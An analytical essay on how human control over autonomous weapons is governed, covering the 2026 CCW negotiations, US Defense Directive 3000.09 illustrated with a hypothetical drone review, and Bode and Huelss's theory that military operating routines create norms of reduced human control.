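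The argument for an implied duty is convincing in showing that somebody has to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to judge the attack. But a commander might foresee the effects of a ten-minute mission over an empty stretch of sea without approving each target or being able to call the weapon back. The duty to judge therefore does not always require those stronger forms of control, and states that want them everywhere need a new rule. The ICRC itself describes its main demands as additional to existing law.

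The drafting history does not settle whether the control clause creates a new duty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the clause from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. That move suggests a new duty, but the clause itself calls for control in order to comply with the law, which fits Turkey's reading.

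If existing law already imposes a duty to keep adequate human control, an attack without it is unlawful now for every state, including Russia and the United States; otherwise, only states that accept a new treaty would have that duty. Some governments that consider existing law sufficient still resisted a text spelling out what it requires because, as the chair acknowledged, they did not regard terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" as agreed legal language. This is a fair objection to those words, but it does not explain why the negotiators deleted the requirement for humans to review targets, since that requirement is easy to understand.

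### The quarrel over "meaningful"

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames much of the deadlock on vocabulary. Some people take "meaningful" control to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count the work of an engineer who programmed part of the targeting years earlier. In his view, the word has lost meaning as states have fought over it. He also finds the term too passive, since an operator may have a switch to stop the weapon and never think of using it.

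He proposes "mindful" control, which requires the operator to pay attention and judge deliberately. A display could help by accepting an approval only after the operator has confirmed from other sources that no civilians are near the target. With such a display, the officer in the invented missile battery could not have approved the launch after only glancing at a second screen fed by the same radar.

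The argument for flexible wording is that states with different interests can agree only on a text that leaves room for different interpretations. Portugal told the group that it was not negotiating a treaty and could therefore be flexible, and the chair said afterwards that consensus requires accommodation. The September report is some evidence for this. Austria, which wants a treaty, and Turkey, which does not want the group's work to lead to one, both accepted the report, though each kept its own interpretation.

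The drafts of 2024 and 2025 are also evidence against Holland Michel's diagnosis. They used "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful", and Turkey's final statement referred to control without any adjective, but delegations still disagreed over concrete measures, such as who must check a target and how predictable a weapon must be. "Mindful" would meet the same resistance, and an inspector would find it harder to verify an operator's attention than the presence of a button. Holland Michel adds that nobody can rush a mindful act, which would seem to rule out the ship's gun unless states made an exception. His more modest suggestion is better. After an attack has harmed civilians, investigators could ask whether the operator paid attention and questioned the machine's advice, whatever adjective the treaty uses.

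Open wording made a common text possible, but everyone could accept it only after negotiators had removed much of what would have guided commanders. Whether the text was a useful first step depended on what the parties did with it at their Seventh Review Conference in November.

### The Review Conference and the consensus rule

Before the conference opened, Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. That is more than the number of parties to the convention, so the count includes states with no say in Geneva. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published a lower count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

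Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine states abstained. The quoted words do not specify a binding instrument, so the vote measures support for negotiations, not for a treaty.

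Austria and its six partners proposed drafting a protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested taking two years. The conference adopted Schialer's two-year timeline but removed the word "protocol".

| Mandate | Task for the expert group | Time | Legal force of the result |
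|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | 30 days over 2024 to 2026 | Left open |
| Seven-state proposal, October 2026 | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days in 2027 | Binding |
| Schialer's proposal, October 2026 | Negotiate a protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Binding |
| Adopted in November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus | 2027 and 2028 | Undecided |

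The group now has to draft a whole instrument, whereas before it had to produce only a list of elements. But the parties will not decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is over. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The description in the title of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, seems the fairest of the three.

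The consensus rule explains much of this outcome. Jurist blames the United States as well as Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, emphasizes Russia's objections, which an all-night session failed to overcome. Either way, a large majority could not get the mandate it wanted. The rule had already affected the text in September, when states that wanted strong provisions had to drop them or leave the group without a report. A state that prefers no treaty is in a stronger position because it loses little if the talks fail.

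Several governments nevertheless want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Korea argued at the preparatory meeting that rules would be effective only if they included the major military states. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned that several competing forums would deepen divisions. A treaty that the United States, Russia and China refused to join would not bind the countries that develop many of these weapons.

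Bode and colleagues answered in 2023 that such a treaty would still be worth having, and that a group of willing states could negotiate it elsewhere. States negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines this way. Russia would probably stay away, since it insists on a forum where it can block proposals. The new mandate preserves that power for the states that remain in Geneva. Russia or the United States can refuse the wording that the group drafts over the next two years, and again when the parties decide whether the instrument should be binding.

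## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States opposed a treaty mandate in Geneva, but it has had its own written rule since 2012. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out what the American armed forces must do before they develop, buy or use an autonomous weapon. Its central standard is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", so its meaning for a particular weapon depends on how engineers test the weapon, instructors train its operators and commanders use it.

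### The directive's history and its status in 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is longer but not much stricter. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flow chart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits. In the department's account, an official called it "a clarification, not a major change".

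In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The requirements below are those of the 2023 version, which any update under this order would replace.

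Under the memorandum, agencies must adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". They must also ensure that the AI is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. The memorandum does not mention human judgment. In a letter to the Pentagon, the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against a revision that shortens testing or limits operators' ability to use such judgment. A Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can change a statute. Repeating the phrase in a statute would still not by itself define it.

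More now depends on the directive because the administration rejects limits set by suppliers. Arms Control Today also reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that the forces depend on.

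The organisations that apply the directive are changing too. In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the directive's 2023 text, the army, navy and other services write the training and certify operators, and the combatant commands must use the weapons accordingly. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If these include training, officers whose mission is to field drones quickly would also certify that operators are ready.

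### Why American officials say "judgment"

Officials deliberately kept the standard loose by using the word "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level depends on the situation, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts, and American delegates give the same reason in Geneva. Officials have a separate reason for preferring "judgment" to "control". According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the official view, people don't have to operate the weapon by hand, but they do have to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

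If the law of war requires a person to weigh an attack, "judgment" describes that duty better than "control" does. Nobody can steer or recall an artillery shell once it is fired, yet an officer may have carefully weighed the target and the danger to civilians before firing. By contrast, the officer in the hypothetical missile battery controlled the launch button but had no time to judge whether the radar label was right.

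The drawback is that the directive leaves unclear when people must exercise judgment and over what. It says that weapons "will be designed to allow" judgment, which is a requirement on the design. A separate clause requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. Neither clause requires a person to consider each target or limits how long before the attack the judgment may be made, so a decision made two hours earlier might count.

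### A notional drone under review

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the armed drone from the earlier example, which circles over a town looking for enemy vehicles. The drone has two modes. In the first, an operator marks a vehicle on a video screen and the drone attacks it. In the second, the drone works without a radio link and attacks any vehicle that its software recognises as an enemy armoured vehicle.

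The designers must ensure that the drone completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further operator input. A trained operator must be able to understand the drone's display, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. The relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology. But the engineers decide how large the area may be, what confidence level the software must reach before it fires, and what the display shows about nearby civilians. They can also leave out the radio link in the second mode, because a drone that breaks off by itself satisfies the clause.

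The tests that follow must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, for instance by disguising vehicles. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. They must also test later software changes to check that these have not weakened critical safety features.

The directive requires only that the risk of unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it does not give an acceptable error rate. An under secretary oversees the work of setting minimum thresholds. Suppose the drone passes over 200 civilian vehicles in one flight and its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At one error in 10,000, the chance is about 2%.

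Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development, and three must approve it again before the Army fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. In the first review, they check that the design has the features needed for human judgment and that a preliminary legal review is complete. In the second, they must confirm that the drone's displays, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment, and that lawyers have finished their review. The text does not define what counts as a demonstration.

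The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, or for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It also exempts weapons that attack equipment under an operator's supervision to defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones. This exemption applies even if the equipment attacked is crewed, and would normally cover a ship's anti-missile gun. The Army's drone is offensive and has an autonomous mode, so it needs approval even if crews expect to use that mode rarely.

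The Army could avoid the review by removing the second mode, or perhaps just by stating that it does not intend to use it, because the exemption depends on how a weapon is "intended to function". For example, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The drone's design and the standard procedure together make it semi-autonomous.

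The directive's glossary relies on procedure even more explicitly. It classes some homing munitions that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use "tactics, techniques, and procedures" to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the sensor switches on. If crews begin launching such a munition on old information, it may find something else and in effect select its own target, even though nobody has changed the software. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside its exemption, but a gradual change in crews' habits could easily go unnoticed.

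In an example from Just Security, aerial scouts see a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. The formation counts as a target that a person has selected, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not say whether the drones may search for them one by one. If they may, the commander's choice of one formation would also permit attacks on any tank in the area.

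The directive may also fail to cover targeting software that runs outside the weapon. The Army might run the program that picks vehicles on a server and send its choices to simple drones, and the directive does not apply to systems that are "not weapon systems". CSIS says that people still look for autonomy in the drone and overlook the software that commands it. CSIS proposes that the definition should cover any software able to select and engage targets without an operator. That seems right, since moving the program from the drone to a server does not give anyone more control over the attack.

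If the reviewers approve the drone, the Army must certify that its operators have been trained in doctrine, in what the drone can do and in the procedures for using it. The Army must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the drone's limits under realistic conditions. The directive does not set minimum hours or a pass mark, or mention automation bias. An instructor could formally comply and still reward operators for speed, as the invented missile crew's instructors did.

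Commanders must then use the drone in keeping with its design, tests, training and approved procedures. Those procedures might require a check for civilians ten minutes before launch, or a second source to confirm every suspected armoured vehicle, but the directive prescribes neither. An article from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, partly because the army's formal doctrine does not yet include them. Units that receive a weapon before its procedures are ready are likely to invent their own.

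In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews. The directive does not define that need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause does not cover the separate duties to test the drone, train its operators and carry out a legal review. Pentagon officials outside the Army would still oversee the testing. But before the Army fields the drone, the three senior officials would no longer have to verify that its displays, training and procedures allow human judgment.

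### Whether the directive shapes practice or follows it

The directive may discipline practice by making it reviewable. To get the drone approved, the Army must submit its displays, manuals and training to officials who do not answer to the Army. These officials can ask why a ten-minute-old check for civilians is good enough. Nobody asked the invented missile crew the same about its eight-second glance. The reviewers must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the drone's surroundings, data and "use" that could cause failures. Including "use" means the monitoring covers routines that drift. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, setting or targets requires new approval.

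The opposing view is that "appropriate" will come to mean whatever is usual in practice. Without a definition, reviewers have to judge a new weapon by comparison, most obviously with weapons already in service. American delegates in Geneva make this kind of comparison when they cite the Phalanx gun as a model. Yet such a gun does not have to go through senior review, because supervised defences are exempt. The general standard and the requirements for testing and training still apply, but the navy can decide for itself whether a sailor with a few seconds to intervene is exercising judgment.

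The directive therefore seems more likely to constrain the drone than the gun. A new offensive weapon with few established routines must pass two reviews, while the anti-missile gun, after decades of accepted use, needs none. This is awkward for the American position, because the practice that officials hold up as a model receives the least review under the directive. Even the drone is constrained only if reviewers sometimes refuse a weapon or make a service change it.

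### What the public can learn about the reviews

In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive does not require anyone to publish approvals, refusals or waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations. A provision drafted in Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, provides for notification when the department grants a waiver.

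Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. But the directive permits such weapons once the senior officials approve them, so its text cannot show whether the officials have approved any. Just Security adds that the department has never directly said that it is not deploying them.

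The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI and its strategy for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on weapons and other projects that use AI. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, writes that officials said these projects did not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's AI guidelines. This is a reason to doubt that a written requirement is enough to change what programmes do, though it does not prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09.

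Each year, the department could publish how many weapons were reviewed, refused, changed after review or covered by waivers, without revealing how any of them works. A low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, because a service might drop a weak proposal after the working group advised against it. The number of weapons changed after review would be more useful, especially if the department said whether the changes were to the software, the display or the training.

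## The argument that operating routines create norms

If Pentagon reviewers judge a new weapon by comparing it with weapons already in service, then the people who designed and operated the older weapons have helped decide how much human judgment is enough. Ingvild Bode and her colleague Hendrik Huelss think something similar happens internationally. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they argued that armed forces create norms by developing, testing and using weapons, often before any public debate. They have since extended the argument, together and separately.

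### What earlier research on norms overlooked

Bode and Huelss began by criticising constructivism, an approach to international relations that explains what states do partly by their shared ideas of proper conduct. They objected first that constructivists looked for the origin of norms almost entirely in public argument. In a well-known account by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, campaigners persuade a critical mass of governments to accept a new norm, and other governments then follow. But weapons usually enter service long before anyone debates them. In a 2024 essay, Bode and Huelss give the example of anti-personnel mines, which armies used widely from the Second World War onwards. States began to discuss them only in the 1970s and banned them in 1997. Soldiers must have had ideas in the meantime about the proper way to lay a minefield, and a researcher who studied only the negotiations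 would miss them.

The second complaint was that constructivists concentrated on fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern what is morally right, and paid less attention to procedural norms, which concern what works. The political scientist Antje Wiener placed standardised procedures at the lowest level of her classification of norms, as ways of putting fundamental norms into effect that people seldom dispute on ethical grounds. Bode and Huelss think procedures can also shape fundamental norms. For instance, the law tells an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, but a drill that gives an operator four seconds to look at a screen limits how far the operator can do so. They add that procedures may be more powerful because so few people argue about them.

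Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, distinguishes legal norms, which prohibit; ethical norms, which prescribe; and procedural norms, which grow out of what people normally do. He considers procedural norms powerful because law and ethics are abstract and distant, while a procedure gives people a practical way to act appropriately.

The first complaint is not entirely new. Wiener wrote in 2014 that people can contest a norm without words, by neglecting it or acting against it. Bode and Huelss acknowledge this, but reply that research on such behaviour still deals with public conduct. They study what happens in design offices, training centres and command posts.

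### The argument step by step

Put together from their publications since 2018, the argument runs as follows:

1. A norm is a group's shared understanding of what conduct is appropriate. It need not be law, and it need not be morally right.
2. People can consider conduct appropriate because it works, and not only because a principle demands it.
3. When people repeat a way of acting and teach it to others, they can come to see it as normal and then as appropriate, even if nobody defends it in public.
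4. For decades, many states have designed weapons with automated targeting, trained crews for them and operated them in similar ways.
5. These ways of working leave operators only a small part in the decision to attack, and armed forces accept that part as adequate.
6. There is therefore already a norm under which reduced human control is appropriate.
7. Diplomats agree that people must keep control but have not settled how much, and they do not examine the existing norm.
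8. Unless they do, that norm will go on determining what "human control" means in practice, whatever states write down.

Few people dispute that states have used such weapons for decades. The argument depends mainly on whether repeated use creates a norm, and whether armed forces consider the operator's small role adequate or only tolerate it.

### How a habit could become a standard

The claim about repetition comes from practice theory, a family of social theories that see social life as made up of patterned, shared ways of acting. The philosopher Theodore Schatzki describes a practice as a bundle of "doings and sayings". In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) separates practices of doing, such as a crew's drill, from practices of saying, such as a speech in Geneva. Her 2021 lecture includes a similar distinction between verbal and non-verbal practices.

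She describes practices of doing as often "operational, bodily performed, and hidden from the public eye". They are operational because they are part of building and using a weapon rather than justifying it. They are bodily because much of the skill lies in trained reactions, such as where to look and when to press. Practice theorists call this tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but could not fully explain. The practices are hidden because they take place where outsiders rarely go, although a crew can also perform its drill in front of journalists.

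Habit alone would not make a norm. The political scientists Emanuel Adler and Vincent Pouliot add that people perform a practice more or less competently, which implies that somebody can tell a good performance from a bad one. In the invented missile battery, an officer who approved a launch after fifteen seconds would have failed the exercise, and the rest of the crew would have known why.

Bode and Huelss use a distinction from the French philosopher Michel Foucault to explain how what is normal comes to be seen as appropriate. Lawmakers typically start with a rule and measure people against it, but people can also take the average of what they already do as the norm and treat departures from it as abnormal. Suppose crews in several batteries happen to spend about eight seconds checking a radar label. Instructors teach new crews to do the same, examiners mark them against it, and engineers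 design the next display on the assumption that eight seconds is enough. By then, an officer who wants to take longer has to give a reason.

Engineers can set such a standard before any crew uses the weapon. Bode and Huelss point out that a broad target profile misses fewer enemy vehicles but also matches more things that are not enemy vehicles. Suppose a town contains 10 enemy vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. With a broad profile, the software recognises 95% of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 0.5% of the civilian ones for targets, so on average it selects 9.5 enemy vehicles and 5 civilian ones. With a narrow profile, the figures are 80% and 0.1%, which gives 8 enemy vehicles and 1 civilian one. Choosing the broad profile therefore means accepting four more mistaken civilian vehicles in return for 1.5 more enemy vehicles. An engineer might make this moral choice while trying to improve a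 test score.

In their 2018 article, Bode and Huelss expected that once one armed force gained an advantage from autonomy, others would feel pressure to follow, and could come to believe that what was useful was also right. They also recorded pressure against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control, and the American services had cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes despite large investments. One analysis they quote found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Routines could therefore have set a demanding standard of control, and establishing whether they have set a weak one requires evidence as well as practice theory.

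### Law, norms and two meanings of state practice

International lawyers already have a theory of how conduct can create rules. Customary international law arises from "a general practice accepted as law", in the words of the Statute of the International Court of Justice. States must behave in a certain way widely and consistently, which lawyers call "state practice", and they must do so in the belief that the law requires or allows it.

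Bode uses "state practices", in the plural, to mean any patterned way in which a state's officials, engineers and soldiers do things, whether or not they hold any belief about the law. A navy that gives a sailor three seconds to stop a gun may never have considered whether the law of war permits this. A lawyer would then find no customary rule on the matter, but Bode would say that the navy may still have helped to shape a norm. The distinction also means that a government cannot turn a routine into a legal right just by pointing out that its crews follow it.

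Bode therefore distinguishes an international legal order from an international normative order. The legal order consists of treaties, declarations, resolutions and established customary law. The normative order contains the accepted ways of interpreting those texts, together with ideas of appropriate conduct that may have no connection with law. She takes the distinction from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, the 2022 book in which she and Huelss examine how these weapons move people further and further from immediate decisions to use force.

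The two orders can diverge, and Bode sees two possible outcomes for human control. Operating routines might gradually change what governments take the core provisions of humanitarian law to mean. The duty to take feasible precautions, for example, might come to require only what an operator can do in a few seconds. Alternatively, the provisions might keep their meaning while crews carry on as before, so that the law stays formally intact but matters less. A court might find a hasty attack lawful in the first case but would find it unlawful in the second, contrary to what the people who trained the crew expected.

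Bode does not say which is more likely. The requirement of human control is easy to erode either way, because she finds it in the spirit of humanitarian law rather than its text. She cites the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who argued that people had always made the decision to use force, so nobody had needed to write down the assumption that they would.

Bode does not treat every repeated practice as a norm. In the same article, she doubts that a shared norm exists for targeted killing, the deliberate killing of selected individuals outside custody, often by drone. The practice has come to seem more acceptable against suspected terrorists, but she finds that only a handful of states, chiefly the United States and Israel, do it regularly, and that many others have kept silent about it. By contrast, at least 89 states operate air defence systems with automated targeting.

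### How delegates respond to existing weapons

Bode found that delegates in Geneva rarely examine the norm she describes. Some ignore the precedents set by existing weapons. Others treat autonomous weapons as a future problem, which excludes existing weapons from the discussion. Still others praise existing weapons as a "gold standard" of direct, meaningful human control, as American delegates have done with the Phalanx. In a companion article on the same negotiations, Bode calls these responses ignoring, distancing and positively acknowledging.

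Public approval from diplomats probably has the strongest effect on a routine. In their 2024 essay, Bode and Huelss expect practitioners to hold on to a routine more firmly after such approval. They expect a routine that delegates ignore to continue unchanged. If delegates criticise a routine, practitioners may rethink it, especially when the criticism leads to a binding rule with verified compliance. Some states may also adopt a new standard while others keep to the old practice, as with nuclear weapons, where the 2021 treaty banning them exists alongside a 1970 treaty that restricts their spread.

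Bode's observations of the talks end in 2021. Delegates have since discussed drafts that deal with training, displays and automation bias, so they no longer ignore operating routines altogether, even if they do not ask how the crew of a particular gun works.

Her interpretation of silence is open to question. She calls silence about targeted killing ambiguous, and rightly notes that lawyers disagree about whether it signals consent. Yet when delegates ignore air defence systems, she concludes that they affirm the norm. A fairer reading is that their silence leaves the norm unchallenged. Still, one reason to treat the cases differently is that most states that are silent about targeted killing do not practise it, while many that are silent about air defence systems operate them.

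Self-interest could also explain what delegates say. A government may praise its anti-missile gun because it wants to keep the gun, whether or not decades of use have shaped its idea of control. The views of people without that interest are a better test. Amoroso and Tamburrini campaign for strict rules, yet they accept human supervision alone for an anti-missile gun, even though a sailor cannot stop every shot. This looks like the effect Bode describes, but they also give a principled reason, that the gun does not target people. They might have reached the same conclusion if nobody had ever built such a gun.

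### The evidence behind the claim

Bode attended the Geneva talks as an observer from 2017 to 2021 and interviewed experts between 2017 and 2020. With Tom Watts, she catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems. They also studied how people and machines interacted in four systems whose crews had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

This evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. Years of observation are a good basis for describing what delegates say. The catalogue shows that many states have weapons with similar automatic functions, but not how crews use them or what they think of their own role. The four close studies come nearest to the operators, but Bode and Watts chose these systems because they had failed. The studies therefore help show what can go wrong, but not how crews work on an ordinary day or how often an operator correctly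 overrules the machine.

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends her earlier work to decision-support systems and loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. At least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions. She finds that most of the models appear able to attack without human authorisation, although their makers usually say that a person stays in charge.

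One of her examples is the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, which had advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision. STM then said an operator fully performs its missions. The company changed its description after the criticism, which is a good reason not to rely on public statements. The case also shows how little outsiders can learn about actual use, since they can't tell from either description what happened in Libya.

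Bode and Huelss acknowledge that routines performed out of public view are hard to study because they produce no speeches or documents. They recommend interviews and participant observation to make these routines visible. So far, Bode has directly observed diplomats more than crews.

### Whether the usual is a norm

A habit can be widespread without being a norm if the people who have it don't think it is right. Most people accept software licences without reading them, but hardly anyone thinks this is the proper way to enter into a contract. Similarly, crews might look at a label for only eight seconds because they have no more time, while believing that eight seconds is far too short.

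Some of Bode and Huelss's wording is open to this objection. In 2018 they wrote that practices can turn into procedural norms "when becoming widespread", and Huelss defines normal action as average behaviour in the statistical sense. An average describes what people do, which is not enough by itself to show that anyone has done something wrong.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom's arguments, as explained in an essay in the journal Glass Bead, support both sides. He argues that norms cannot all be explicit rules. People have to know how to apply a rule correctly, and if they needed another rule for that, they would need a further rule to apply the second one, and so on without end. Some standards must therefore already exist in what people do, as Bode and Huelss's argument requires. But Brandom also denies that such a standard is simply a regularity in behaviour. If the norm were whatever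 crews regularly do, crews as a whole could never be wrong. *Normativity in practice*, an article about global protests, makes the related criticism that practice researchers in international relations treat practices mainly as patterns and overlook the criteria by which people judge them.

Bode has a good reply, because her definition of a norm requires an understanding of what is appropriate, and she says that not every practice shapes a norm. Adler and Pouliot's point about competence also gives a way to tell correct from incorrect performance. The argument therefore holds if repetition counts towards a norm only when people also treat departures from the routine as faults.

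This reply is harder to use because Bode and Huelss write in the 2024 essay that it is usually not feasible to separate the normal from the normative in actual cases, and they leave open whether every norm contains an idea of what is right. This weakens the argument more than they acknowledge. If researchers cannot separate the two, they cannot show that a routine has gone from being usual to being accepted as proper, and the claim that armed forces regard reduced control as appropriate loses much of its content. Bode and Huelss would do better to say that the separation is difficult and to look for cases where it is possible, such as crews who follow a routine but complain about it.

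A further problem is that "normal" is used in two senses. Both Huelss's article and the 2024 essay discuss Skynet, an American surveillance programme that searched for unusual patterns in the phone data of 55 million people in Pakistan. It flagged the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of his travel and calls, which were part of his reporting. Here the software calculated what was normal for the people under surveillance, whereas in the missile battery "normal" refers to how the crew itself works. An unusual phone record does not break any norm that the phone's owner accepts. If Skynet reflects a norm, it is the analysts' norm of treating unusual movements as grounds for suspicion, and evidence for it would have to come from the analysts' conduct, not from the software's calculations.

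### Finding a norm that nobody states

The claim that an unstated norm exists is hard to disprove. If delegates praise a routine, Bode can say that they affirm the norm, and if they ignore the routine, she can say that they leave the norm in force. The claim is testable only if someone says in advance what would count against it.

Reactions to mistakes are a promising source of evidence for norms. Huelss notes that after an American Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003, the authorities cleared the crew of wrongdoing because it had followed procedure. He takes this as a sign that a norm of acceptable human control had emerged. The decision is the right kind of evidence because someone had to judge whether the crew had acted properly. But officials can excuse a crew and still condemn the procedure it followed. The army's later decisions about training would show whether it considered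 the procedure adequate.

Other findings would be evidence against the norm's existence. For example, instructors might teach a short check but tell students that it is inadequate, or commanders might praise an operator who lost time by questioning the machine. If armies with the same weapon required very different amounts of checking, there might be several national norms but no international one.

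Similar routines in many countries would not prove that those countries share a norm. The sociologist Max Weber observed that when it starts to rain and many people in a street open their umbrellas, they are all reacting to the rain and not to each other. Navies may likewise give their sailors three seconds to respond because they face equally fast missiles. To show that the navies share a norm, a researcher would need evidence that they learn from one another. They plausibly do, since exporters supply manuals and instructors with their weapons and allied forces train together, but a catalogue of technical features cannot show this.

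### Procedures that exist in writing

Armed forces write down many of their procedures, and it seems odd to call a norm non-verbal if it comes from a drill that crews learned from a manual. Huelss accepts that manuals and training courses can set out procedures formally, but he believes that procedures more often arise without guidelines or by departing from them. He gives no figures for this, and it probably varies between weapons. For example, an air defence crew is likely to have a thick manual, while a drone unit in its first months of war may have none.

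Bode can answer that officials never have to defend a confidential manual in public. This answer is sound, but somebody wrote the manual and may have thought carefully about whether eight seconds was enough. The norm may therefore have arisen from deliberate decisions, each made by a staff officer about one weapon. Bode's claim that states did not intend the present norm remains plausible if it refers to the overall result, because nobody ever decided how much control all these weapons together should leave to humans.

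She herself calls the distinction between saying and doing "ideal-typical". An ideal type is a category deliberately simplified to help a researcher see a contrast, and no real case fits it exactly. Diplomats, for example, have tacit skills of their own, such as knowing when others will take an objection seriously. Under Schatzki's definition, too, every practice includes both doings and sayings.

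The caveat is reasonable, but it means Bode cannot attribute a norm to wordless action alone when instructions, briefings and manuals accompany the action at every stage. Her case would be stronger if she distinguished practices by whether they are public rather than by whether they are put into words. The problem with the eight-second check would then be that the passengers on an airliner had no chance to object to it.

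### Why Bode criticises the norm she describes

Bode and Watts condemned the norm they found in air defence. In her 2025 policy note, Bode writes that policymakers should explicitly choose the final standard of human control, rather than let it result from practices that accumulate without reflection. She regards this as an ethical choice.

Bode thinks part of the problem is that nobody has specified what the human is there to do. A person in the process might be expected to correct the machine's errors, stop it in an emergency, slow decisions down, take responsibility or protect the dignity of those under attack. These tasks require different amounts of time, information and authority. An operator with an emergency switch may be able to stop a malfunctioning gun, but cannot use the switch to judge whether a particular target is lawful. Bode wants governments to assign each task to particular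 people, from the design of a weapon to its use. She also wants them to examine where working with the machine helps or hinders those people, weigh the results according to the risk, and draw on research from other fields where human error can be deadly.

The European Research Council funded her project, and in its *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* she says that choices made during design often determine whether an operator can understand and question a machine's output. Once a weapon is in service, there are limits to what anyone can change.

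Bode's proposals for new public rules are compatible with her theory. She and Huelss claim only that routines are one source of norms, so public rules can still make a difference, and they describe public deliberation as vital for drawing attention to harmful norms. Their theory implies that a rule requiring human control will change the norm only if it also changes how engineers design the display, how instructors grade the crew and how much time the crew has to decide.

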